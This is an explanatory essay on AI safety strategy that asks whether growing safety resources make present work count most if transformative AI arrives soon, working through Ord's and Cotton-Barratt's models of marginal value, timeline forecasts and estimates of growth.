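# Does the expected growth of AI safety resources make present work matter most if AI comes soon?

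## The argument and where it came from

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research on how to make such systems behave as their developers intend, and policy work on how companies and governments should handle them. Nobody knows how long the field has to finish this work. The usual deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Beliefs about how long that will take are called AI timelines, and a future is called a short-timeline or long-timeline world depending on whether transformative AI arrives soon or late. Some authors use a different milestone, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or the full automation of AI research. These milestones could be years apart.

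The AI safety field is small, but many people in it expect more money, working time and attention to go to preventing AI catastrophes as AI becomes more prominent. According to one argument, if these safety resources do grow, people working on safety today should care most about the worlds in which AI comes soon.

### The argument in steps

1. Safety resources will grow over time.
2. A long-timeline world therefore receives far more total effort than a short-timeline world. Total effort, written *r*, means all the safety resources spent in a given world before the date by which the problem has to be solved.
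3. Extra effort does less good the more effort there is.
4. So a unit of present work does more good if transformative AI comes soon than if it comes late.

Some people also conclude that present work should focus on scenarios where AI comes soon, but the first four steps alone don't support that conclusion.

For example, a field of ten people that grows by 15% a year would pass 100 researcher-years of total work in its seventh year and 2,000 in its twenty-fifth. A researcher-year is the equivalent of one person working full time for a year. Without growth, the same ten people would need 200 years to reach 2,000, so most of the difference between the two totals comes from growth rather than from the extra years alone.

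Suppose that transformative AI arrives at one of those two points. The first year's work of the original ten people is a tenth of the field's total work in the short-timeline world and one two-hundredth in the long-timeline world. How much this matters depends on step 3. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. If a doubling adds five percentage points (an invented figure), going from 90 researcher-years to 100 adds about 0.76 of a point, while going from 1,990 to 2,000 adds about 0.036. The same ten researcher-years therefore raise the chance of success about 21 times as much in the short-timeline world.

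Economists would call this a difference in marginal value, the good done by one more unit of effort given all the other effort that will be made. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value is inversely proportional to total effort, *r*, so it is about a twentieth as large in a world with twenty times the total effort. The example also makes a more questionable assumption, that the field would have grown just as fast without that first year of work. If early work causes the later growth, the result is quite different.

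### Probability, leverage and share

It is easy to confuse how likely a timeline is, how much leverage a person has in it, and what share of the work that person does.

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be true, regardless of how likely it is. Steps 1 to 4 are only about leverage. To decide what to work on, one has to multiply leverage by probability. In the example, someone who gives the short timeline a 20% chance and the long one 80% should expect about five times as much good from work aimed at the short one. Someone who gives the short timeline a 2% chance should aim at the long one. The break-even point is a little under 5%. So a person can accept the whole argument, think that AI will probably come late, and still work on early scenarios. Two people can also agree about leverage but choose differently because they disagree about how likely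 each timeline is.

Share is one component of leverage, and it is larger when a problem or scenario is more neglected, meaning that others put less effort into it. But a large share does not guarantee much leverage. If transformative AI arrived next month, ten people might supply a good part of all the remaining work and achieve nothing, because no company or government could act on their results in time. Share also would not matter if returns did not diminish. If the two-thousandth researcher-year were as useful as the first, ten people would add the same amount however many others were working. Leverage also depends on the stakes. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out that later risks might be larger, which would raise the leverage of preparing for them.

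### Ord's essay and Cotton-Barratt's reply

The discussion began with advice that mostly supported the opposite conclusion. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when different kinds of work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) do the most good. He named five effects that bear on the answer.

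Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the value that early work loses because people see distant problems poorly. He imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer and then learns that AI was not the most critical risk, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She did nothing foolish, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it is done.

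The remaining effects favour working sooner:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, a correction is worth more the earlier it comes.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree pays off over more years if one takes it at the start of a career. Ord counted only lasting gains that need little upkeep, and he included making an organisation less likely to collapse.
- **Growth.** Present labour can buy later labour. Money in the stock market might pay for twice as much work two or three decades on. Recruiting can do far better, and Ord thought that an early hour of it could well produce a hundred later hours, at least until the most easily persuaded people have joined. He also warned that a movement which grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.
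- **Serial depth.** This is the number of steps that must come one after another, so that adding people cannot hurry them. A builder cannot start the tenth storey before the ninth. Deep research may be similar, which is a reason to start some of it early. Ord was least sure of this effect, since the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that the following decade should go first to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that most direct research on specific risks should wait. He thought specific research done at once might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might have ten times the value. His case relied on AI being decades away. In a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median year by which there would be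 an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the leading researchers among them had said 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, over which it would be hard to foresee which research would be useful, and growth would have time to compound. Ord did allow for some early research, because it could help the movement find out whether a risk was credible, win academic respect and give recruits something concrete.

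The five effects leave out the possibility that other people's future work makes one's own less needed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the same institute, added this point the next year in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He accepted that Ord's considerations largely favour doing indirect work first, then asked what changes if nobody knows when the risk will arrive. Many people will be able to work on late risks, he wrote, but "only we are in a position to mitigate early risks". People working in 2015 could therefore supply a much larger share of the total labour on early risks than on late ones, because later risks leave more time and may attract more attention in a richer world. If additional work has diminishing returns, this makes direct research aimed at early AI more attractive than the probability of early AI alone would suggest. Based on the models in his report, he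 tentatively concluded that the field was underinvesting in early scenarios.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt drew different but compatible lessons from nearsightedness. For Ord it was a reason to put off direct work. For Cotton-Barratt it was also a reason to aim any direct work done now at near scenarios, because they are easier to foresee. He added that near and distant scenarios call for different work. If AI is coming soon, researchers may do best to make assumptions about what kind of AI it will be and solve the problem for that case. If it is decades off, persuading more people to enter the field has time to produce results. This difference matters because the argument doesn't affect decisions about work that would be equally useful in 2028 and 2045.

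Ord gave weight to the same consideration in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He wrote that safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later, which multiplies the value of direct work now. He thinks this sometimes outweighs the chance that a long project finishes too late.

### How far apart the forecasts are

At the end of 2026, serious forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, are at the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect that an AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks their forecasts are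 moving in the right direction but puts the chance of an AI that can replace those researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He still gave 2038 when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in the summer, though he could not rule out nine months. The expert panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the late end. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's median for AGI is 2050, with AGI defined demandingly as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost.

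Neither the early nor the late forecasts are secure. The early ones rest heavily on a November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported, and OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter research tasks than the popular forecasts imply. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little, especially superforecasters (people with the best records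 in geopolitical prediction). That should lower confidence in the late dates, though a good record over 18 months would not make anyone reliable over 25 years.

The argument matters only to someone who thinks AI could come either early or late. Someone certain of one date, whether 2027 or 2050, has no other timelines to weigh against it. On this evidence, being certain of either date doesn't look reasonable.

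The terms have also changed meaning, which can mislead readers of the older papers. Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean within two decades, up to 2035, and "later" to mean roughly the five decades after that. Today a median forecast of 2038 counts as fairly long. If AI arrives in two years rather than twenty, much less total work will go into safety beforehand, so present workers will supply a larger share of it, but they will also have much less time to be useful.

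### Three positions

People who accept that safety resources will grow still disagree about what to do. One camp holds that present work should favour early scenarios, for the reasons in steps 1 to 4. A second follows Ord's 2014 advice and holds that growth is a reason to prepare for later AI, because work done now can enlarge all the work that follows. Much of the disagreement between these two camps depends on whether the field's growth is self-fed, meaning that earlier safety work causes it, or outside growth, which would have happened anyway. A third camp disputes step 2, arguing that money and people may arrive in response to what AI systems can do, and not because years have passed. A long-timeline world might then have many years of little safety work followed by the same late surge, and its total effort would be larger by much less than if resources grew steadily over time.

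There is evidence on all of this, though it is not always clear-cut. Records show how fast safety staff and funding have grown. Another question is serial depth, meaning whether a large sum in 2035 can buy what a small team might have started in 2026. AI systems may also end up doing most of the safety work themselves, particularly during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Their labour could then far exceed the human total whether timelines are short or long, and the shares in the example above would matter much less.

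## The case that present work counts for more if AI comes soon

Cotton-Barratt turned the case for favouring early scenarios into a formula in 2015. Later versions of the argument mostly restate parts of this formula in words, so it is useful for seeing what someone has to believe to accept the conclusion.

### Cotton-Barratt's first model

Cotton-Barratt compared the value of one extra unit of work on each of two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives by 2035, and L is the same problem if it arrives in the following five decades. He ignored later arrivals because current work probably matters less for them.

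The value of the extra unit, v, is the probability of facing the problem, p, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it, m. People can at least guess at p. Hardly anyone can guess directly at m, the chance that one more researcher-year makes the difference between a safe outcome and a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt therefore modelled m as n divided by total effort, r. The other quantity, n, adjusts for nearsightedness: it measures how useful an hour of work on the problem is today, compared with an hour just before AI arrives. Dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L gives:

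v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

If the answer is above 1, an extra unit of work does more good on the early problem. The last fraction has L on top because a larger total makes each extra unit worth less.

Cotton-Barratt weighted total effort by its relevance. A year spent studying the quirks of one company's current model might count fully towards r(S) and hardly at all towards r(L), while a year spent on a general method for checking what an AI system is doing might count towards both. He also assumed that work done now doesn't affect how much work other people do later, though he didn't think this was accurate, and in his second model he assumed the opposite.

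### Why returns might be logarithmic

Writing m as n/r assumes logarithmic returns. In an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt explained why someone might expect them.

Suppose that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that any effort short of D achieves nothing, while D solves it completely. Someone who knew D would not see diminishing returns. But for some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values, nobody can estimate D to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing D. Someone that ignorant has little reason to think that D lies between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years rather than between 2,000 and 4,000, so each doubling of effort has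 about the same chance of reaching D.

Let D be the effort needed to solve the problem, x the least effort that could plausibly solve it, and y the most. Suppose that D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between x and y. The chance of having solved the problem after spending z is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that one more unit solves it is the derivative, 1 / (z × ln(y/x)). Since ln(y/x) is constant, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

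If a problem might need anywhere from 10 to 10 million researcher-years, each doubling of the work done on it adds about five percentage points to the chance of solving it.

The width of the range makes only a modest difference. If the early problem's difficulty could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range and the late problem's anywhere in a millionfold range, the constants differ only by a factor of two, so Cotton-Barratt left them out of the simple formula. The distribution also does not have to be perfectly flat. In the example he drew, the flat approximation was off by not much more than a factor of two across the middle of the range.

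Another reason to expect diminishing returns in a field with many problems is that researchers tend to solve the easy ones first. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for such fields, using "law" loosely, as in Moore's law. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached a similar conclusion in 1978 from historical data showing that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially, the pattern that logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States follow the same pattern, although a shortage of easy targets may be only part of the explanation. Both examples come from large, mature fields, so they are weak evidence about how quickly returns diminish in AI safety, which is neither large nor mature.

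### What the 2015 estimates imply

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the formula's three ratios. Eight estimated p(S)/p(L) after a discussion. Their median was 0.22, equivalent to an 18% chance that AI comes early, given that it comes within 70 years. Five people estimated each of the other two ratios without a discussion. The median for n(S)/n(L) was 1.5, meaning that present work on the early problem was 50% better aimed than present work on the late one. The median for r(L)/r(S) was 10.

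Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and then by 10 gives 3.3. On these estimates, extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

That figure comes from very few guesses, which vary a lot. The estimates of the probability ratio ran from 0.17 to 1.7. The five answers for nearsightedness were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so one person thought present work was better suited to the late problem. The answers for total effort were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. Early work comes out about an eighth as valuable as late work if we multiply the lowest estimates, and about 150 times as valuable if we multiply the highest. Perhaps no single person held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the answer.

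The estimates of total effort differed the most, with the highest 21 times the lowest. The probability estimates seem more consistent, since at least four of the eight fell between 0.17 and 0.22, but the discussion beforehand may have made them more similar.

Cotton-Barratt leaned towards more work on early scenarios, but he thought that neither of the two problems was several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other. If so, an unusually good opportunity to help with one will often beat an ordinary opportunity to help with the other.

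The probabilities have changed more since 2015 than anything else in the formula. Cotton-Barratt wrote then that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon. In a 2026 reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. For someone with those beliefs, AI is as likely to come within five years as after, so p(S)/p(L) is 1 if five years is the dividing line. That person no longer has the main reason the 2015 calculation gave for working on late scenarios, which was the low probability of early AI.

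### How growth widens the gap in effort

People can calculate r(L)/r(S) from a guess at the growth rate. Suppose that yearly effort grows at a steady rate g, so that it multiplies by x = (1 + g)^5 every five years. If the field does one block of work in its first five years, it does x blocks in the next five, then x², then x³. Twenty years of effort is therefore 1 + x + x² + x³ times the first five years' effort.

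| Growth per year | Effort over 15 years, relative to 5 years | Effort over 20 years, relative to 5 years | Size in year 20 of a field that starts with 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 500 |
| 21% | 10 | 28 | 19,000 |
| 30% | 19 | 70 | 73,000 |
| 57% | 102 | 970 | 2.6 million |

The 21% and 30% rates come from counts of the field's staff. The 57% rate is included because of a claim one reader made in 2022, in a discussion of whether safety researchers should work at universities or AI companies. David Krueger had explained why he chose a university in *AI x-risk reduction*, and he published an update in September 2022. He argued that people should not simply plan for the timeline they think most likely, because they might have more influence over a different one. He suggested that longer timelines might be easier to influence.

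The reader agreed that influence matters but thought it favoured short timelines. The comment argued that if the community kept growing at its current pace, total effort might be almost 1,000 times as great in worlds with 20-year timelines as in worlds with 5-year timelines. Effects on the 5-year worlds might then be 1,000 times as important.

As the table shows, the field would have to grow by about 57% a year for two decades, doubling roughly every 18 months, to produce a gap that large. A very small field can do this for a while, but 500 people would have to become 2.6 million by year 20. Growth would much more likely slow down. The gap is still large at ordinary rates. Someone who expects 21% growth should think that a 20-year world gets 28 times as much effort as a 5-year one, nearly three times the median guess in 2015.

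The same reader gave a much smaller figure when directly estimating how much value is lost to delay. On this estimate, work whose benefits come a decade later is worth about a tenth as much. The reader started with a twentyfold penalty for neglectedness, then halved it because the problem should be easier to make progress on with more time. Someone else replied with a best guess of a factor of three to five per decade, adding that a factor of ten didn't seem crazy.

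These lower figures fit the table better. Going from 5 years to 15 multiplies total effort by about 10 if the field grows at 21% a year and by about 19 at 30%, so a twentyfold penalty implies growth of about 31%. If the person who replied also allowed for a doubling in tractability, a penalty of three to five times per decade implies growth of 12 to 21%. The claim of 1,000 times would imply a penalty of around a hundredfold for the same decade.

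Uncertainty about growth narrows the gap further. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the formula should use the expected value of 1/r, which can differ greatly from 1 divided by the expected value of r. Suppose the late world is equally likely to get twice as much effort as the early world or 50 times as much. On average it gets 26 times as much. But an extra unit of late work is worth half as much as early work in one case and a fiftieth as much in the other, an average of 0.26, so early work is worth only about four times as much as late work. Someone who thinks the field has a good chance of stagnating should therefore not rely on the large numbers in the table, even if their average forecast for its growth is high.

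### If returns are not logarithmic

A 28-fold gap in effort makes early work 28 times as valuable only if returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of his models depended quite a bit on this assumption.

There is some evidence that returns diminish, but more slowly than logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a research field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with the square root of the total in young ones. Cotton-Barratt noted that nobody knows how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks a field's progress. But his theory also allows for higher returns at the very start of a field, and AI safety is a young field.

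If the chance of success rises with the square root of total effort, the value of an extra unit of effort is inversely proportional to that square root. A 28-fold gap then makes early work about 5 times as valuable, a 70-fold gap about 8 times, and even the 970-fold gap only about 31 times.

The change removes the modest preference for early work in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model. His median estimate of a tenfold gap in effort becomes a factor of 3.2, and 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 is about 1, so the two problems come out about equal. The preference therefore depended on logarithmic returns, or something close to them, as well as on the estimates.

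Returns can also increase with effort. When Covid appeared, nobody had spent anything on a Covid vaccine, but raising spending from one million dollars to two million would have achieved almost nothing, because distributing doses to billions of people costs far more than that. Cotton-Barratt described the general case. If a problem has a part of unknown difficulty plus a routine part that takes 1,000 units of work, nobody can solve it with less than 1,000, so the first few hundred units are no use unless others supply the rest. He also considered problems with a slow method that is certain to work after a known amount of effort. The value of extra effort then jumps as the total approaches that amount, and a well-funded world where AI comes late might be the only one to reach it.

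AI safety could be like this if a safe system requires a long programme of testing that no one can complete in three years. The reader who made the 1,000-times claim accepted this possibility, but argued that it could reverse the conclusion only for someone who was very confident about how hard the problem is, or who thought success was extremely unlikely if AI comes soon.

An example shows roughly how confident such a person would have to be. Suppose that the field grows at 21% a year, so that the 20-year world gets 28 times as much effort as the 5-year world. Suppose also that the best guess for the difficulty of the problem is the amount of work the 20-year world will produce, with uncertainty around it that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This assumption is quite unfavourable to early work, because it gives the 20-year world an even chance of success.

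If the true difficulty has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the best guess, the early world has a 7% chance of success, and an extra unit of work there is still worth about ten times as much as in the late world. If people know the difficulty better, so that it has the same chance of being within a factor of about three, the early world's chance of success falls to roughly 0.2%, and an extra unit of work is worth more than twice as much in the late world as in the early one.

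The reader was broadly right. The preference for early work holds even under much pessimism about early scenarios, unless we know precisely enough how hard the problem is to say that it can't be solved in the time available. It seems doubtful that anyone knows the difficulty of AI safety to within a factor of three, but people who think early scenarios are beyond help are in effect claiming to know it about that precisely.

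### Which deadline to work on first

A thought experiment from 2023 gives a different reason to focus on the early scenario. In it, 500 people are the only ones who will ever work on AI safety, and AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2033 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2043. If the group splits evenly between the two dates and 2033 passes without AI, all 500 people would spend the next decade preparing for 2043. The late scenario would then get 7,500 person-years of work, and the early one 2,500. To give each scenario 5,000, all 500 people would have to spend the first ten years preparing for 2033.

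Logarithmic returns provide a reason to equalise the totals. Under such returns, an extra unit of work on a scenario is worth the scenario's probability divided by the total effort spent on it. If that number is higher for one scenario than for another, the group can do better by moving people to it. The best plan therefore gives each scenario effort in proportion to its probability, as far as timing allows.

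Let k be the amount of work the group will do between the two deadlines, divided by the amount it does before the first. The share of the early work that should go to the first deadline is then that deadline's probability multiplied by (1 + k), capped at 100%. In the example, k is 1, so everyone should work on the 2033 deadline if its probability is 50%, and half the group should if its probability is 25%. If the second deadline were 2038 instead of 2043, k would be 0.5, and a 50% probability would mean that three-quarters of the group should work on the first deadline.

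The original example holds the group at 500, and growth makes the result much more extreme. If the group grows by 21% a year, it does 6.7 times as much work in its second decade as in its first. Everyone should then start with the 2033 deadline if its probability is above about 13%. At 30% growth, the threshold is about 7%.

These calculations assume that work on one deadline is useless for the other, so real decisions are less stark. They also assume that work for 2043 is just as good if people start it in 2033. That is false for work that has to go through a long series of stages, such as negotiating a treaty, or that compounds, such as building a movement.

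A lot of work on late scenarios can wait, whereas work on early scenarios has to be done now if it is to be done at all. This may be the most persuasive form of the argument, since it doesn't depend much on how quickly returns diminish. It also means that expecting AI too soon is easier to correct than expecting it too late. People who prepare for 2030 and find in 2031 that AI is still far away can change their plans, but people who prepare for 2045 and find in 2029 that AI has arrived can't go back and do the work they put off.

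A 2026 list of considerations on both sides of the question includes this point under "option value" and gives three other reasons to favour short timelines. Two of them, neglectedness and predictability, are already in Cotton-Barratt's formula. The third applies to people who think that a catastrophe is unlikely overall. For them, much of the danger may come from AI arriving unusually early, so a person worried about extinction should work on that scenario. On the other side, the list includes the points that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that the current US administration may be unusually unreceptive to AI regulation. Its author did not know how the considerations balance out.

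The same list helps show which decisions the argument affects. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if timelines are very short, and work on US government policy matters on almost any timeline. Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matter more on medium and long timelines. The argument would therefore give someone much more reason to leave a long career path for a job at an AI company than to leave a job in Washington.

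### Reasons that don't depend on share

Greenblatt's reply to Ord is one of the clearer recent statements of the case. He agreed with much of Ord's essay, including the advice to take a wide range of dates seriously, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The smaller amount of safety work that would be done if AI comes soon was only one of his reasons.

He gave several reasons for thinking that people have more leverage if AI comes soon. Less will have changed by the time it arrives, so it is easier to plan for. Short timelines are also more dangerous, and he thinks most interventions do more good in more dangerous worlds. Finally, he expects people to think better about concrete problems that are close to them.

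The claim about danger is the easiest of these to dispute, because a dangerous world isn't necessarily easy to improve. Effort makes the most difference when the outcome could go either way, since one more person won't do much to change an outcome that is nearly certain, whether good or bad. So a rise in the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 40% would probably increase leverage, but a rise from 60% to 99% would reduce it. Greenblatt said that this part of his view depends on how high he thinks the risk is and which interventions he thinks are best.

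He also argued that work aimed at short timelines carries over well to long ones, while work aimed at long timelines carries over less well to short ones. For example, technical research on overseeing current AI systems should still have some value if AGI takes 15 years, but a programme for secondary-school students will do very little if AGI takes two. But if timelines are long, researchers may eventually abandon today's methods of building AI, which would make a lot of research on those methods useless.

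Another participant in the discussion doubted that focusing on short timelines does little harm if AI turns out to be far away. This person wrote that AI companies justify building more advanced systems by saying that AI is coming soon and had better be in responsible hands, and that the companies then speed it up. Greenblatt's claim was about safety work, so the objection doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to use the argument carefully.

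The counterargument Greenblatt took most seriously is that a large part of the work should go towards making a surviving civilisation better, rather than towards survival itself, and that such work has more leverage when there is more time. He didn't accept either claim at the time, but he was very uncertain about both.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes the usual shorter version of this case, which cites only neglectedness and a higher risk of AI takeover. It treats both as important but argues that they leave out major considerations in favour of longer timelines. The formula has the same limitation, since it shows how much a difference in total effort is worth if everything else is equal, which people who favour long timelines mostly deny.

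### Whether early scenarios are still neglected

Krueger also objected that many people may already plan around early dates, in which case short timelines may be less neglected than the argument implies. He didn't estimate how many people do this.

Cotton-Barratt had expected the opposite in 2015. If the chance of early AI really is 1%, there is a 99% chance that someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will look foolish, and that even the 1% estimate will seem too high in hindsight. He thought this would put people off preparing, although he could also see a case that people would be drawn to risks that felt close and concrete.

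The embarrassment he had in mind probably has much less influence today, at least inside the field. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a post its author wrote in half an hour, describes many newcomers who come to believe in short timelines and a high risk of catastrophe, then immediately drop everything to work on research that might pay off quickly. According to the post, many of them may lack the skills to make much difference if timelines are short. Ord likewise thinks that the professionals working on the AI transition "are already hedging strongly against early transformative AI". The three accounts agree, though none of them is a measurement.

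The formula can show how much crowding would matter. We again assume growth of 21% a year, and compare a scenario where AI comes in 5 years with one where it comes in 20. We also assume that work on one does nothing for the other. If only 10% of the field's first five years of work goes to the early scenario and all other work goes to the late one, the late scenario receives 277 times as much work as the early one. If the early scenario's share of those five years is 90%, the late one receives 30 times as much. Even if that share is 100%, the late one eventually receives 27 times as much.

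Crowding can therefore reduce the advantage of early work by a factor of about ten. That could change the decision of someone who thinks early AI is very unlikely. With a 2% chance of early AI, the odds against it are 49 to 1, so an advantage of 277 is enough to justify working on the early scenario, but an advantage of 30 is not. For someone who gives early AI a 20% chance, the odds against it are only 4 to 1, and crowding doesn't change the conclusion. Krueger's objection can't reverse the argument by itself if the field is going to grow anyway, because future recruits can work only on the late scenario.

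It has more force when someone is choosing between specific kinds of work. A reader who disagreed with Ord about hedging thought the field has too many people trying to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and too few trying to delay the arrival of transformative AI. The shorter timelines are, the less likely alignment research is to finish in time, which makes delay look better by comparison. This reader also said that almost no research on the other problems AI may cause addresses how to solve them if timelines are short. If that is right, many alignment researchers could be working on scenarios where AI comes soon while other work on those scenarios is badly neglected. A newcomer persuaded by the general argument should then be wary of joining whichever short-timeline project already has the most people.

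Crowding could also damage work on later scenarios. Cotton-Barratt worried that if short-timeline work grew large enough to suggest that AI was definitely coming soon, the field would look silly when AI didn't arrive on schedule, and would then struggle to win attention for AI that came later. He thought people could guard against this, but the danger is greater for a field that is well known and has forecast specific years.

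## The case that growth favours preparing for later AI

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that present work has no effect on later work, an assumption he doubted. Researchers train newcomers, and books and papers bring people into the field, so some later work happens only because of earlier work. If that is true of most later work, growth is no longer a reason to discount present work on scenarios where AI comes late, because adding to the field now also adds to the work that grows out of it.

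### Cotton-Barratt's second model

His second model assumes the opposite extreme, in which growth is exponential and driven entirely by past work. If someone adds 1% to the total work done so far on the problem, the total stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose that people have done h researcher-years of work so far and that the total grows at an annual rate g. If AI arrives in T years, the total by then is h × (1 + g)^T. One extra researcher-year today makes it (h + 1) × (1 + g)^T. Under logarithmic returns, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total, which is now ln(h + 1) + T × ln(1 + g). The second term is the same with or without the extra year, so the gain is ln(h + 1) − ln(h), or roughly 1/h, and does not depend on when AI arrives.

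Suppose a field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work and receives ten more, which attract enough people to raise its later total by 1%. If AI arrives when the total would have been 8,000, the field will have done 8,080, and if AI arrives when it would have been 64,000, the field will have done 64,640. If each doubling of the total adds five percentage points to the chance of success, the extra work adds about 0.07 of a point in both cases. If the ten researcher-years had attracted nobody, they would have added about 0.009 of a point in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

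Comparing the early problem, S, with the late problem, L, then gives:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Here p is again the probability of facing each problem, but h includes only past work, whereas r in the first model also included future work. Five researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated h(L)/h(S) at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10, so none of them thought the early problem had received more work. Multiplying the median of 3 by the median probability ratio of 0.22 gives 0.66, so by these estimates work on the late problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

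This result is no more certain than the first model's. Under the lowest estimates, late work is about six times as valuable as early work, while under the highest, early work is 17 times as valuable as late work. The second model also leaves out nearsightedness. Including the median estimate that present work on the early problem was 50% better aimed raises 0.66 to 0.99, which makes work on the two problems about equally valuable. Leaving it out is reasonable for recruitment, because someone who attracts good colleagues doesn't have to foresee what they will work on, but it is harder to justify for research.

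Under the second model, the case for late work could be stronger today, even though early AI now looks much more likely. For someone who thinks early and late AI are equally likely, the probabilities cancel out, and work is more valuable on whichever problem has received less of it. If three-quarters of the work had gone to the early problem (an invented figure), work on the late one would be three times as valuable. Ord's impression that professionals in the field already hedge strongly against early AI suggests that the balance of work may have shifted towards the early problem since 2015.

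### How much of the growth is self-fed

Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth probably lay between them. Besides treating all growth as the result of earlier work, the second model assumes that growth doesn't level off before AI arrives and that work on one problem doesn't encourage work on the other. He considered both assumptions unrealistic, though he wasn't sure which problem the latter favoured.

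The assumption that growth never levels off matters a lot. In a field that grows by 21% a year, a permanent 1% boost means reaching every future size 19 days early. While growth continues, that head start is worth the same whenever AI arrives. But if the field stops growing after 15 years because it has run out of suitable recruits, the boost only gets it to its maximum size 19 days sooner, and those 19 days are a shrinking share of the total as more years of work follow.

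For cases between the two extremes, suppose that existing work produces a share s of the field's growth rate and that the rest of the growth would arrive in the same amounts anyway. An extra unit of work then grows at s times the field's rate. If the field's total work grows by a factor of G between the early deadline and the late one, work on the early problem is worth G^(1 − s) times as much as work on the late one, before accounting for how likely each deadline is. This assumes logarithmic returns and equal past work on the two problems.

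The table compares a world where AI comes in 5 years with one where it comes in 20, in a field that grows by 21% a year. G is then about 17. (It is lower than the 28-fold gap calculated earlier because it includes work done before today.)

| Share of growth that is self-fed | Value of early-aimed work relative to late-aimed work | Chance of early AI needed to favour early-aimed work |
|---|---|---|
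| 0% | 17 | 5% |
| 25% | 8.5 | 11% |
| 50% | 4.2 | 19% |
| 75% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Someone who gives the 5-year world a 20% chance and the 20-year world an 80% chance should therefore prepare for the 5-year world unless more than about half of the growth is self-fed. If we use the 2015 medians and again ignore nearsightedness, preparing for later AI is better once the self-fed share exceeds about 65%.

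Cotton-Barratt gave no estimate of this share, and examples don't settle it. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, a term Ord didn't know. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. This growth looks self-fed, though governments would probably have wanted advice about AI by now even if Dafoe had done something else. The money that employees of AI companies may give to safety is mostly outside growth, since it depends on how well the companies do.

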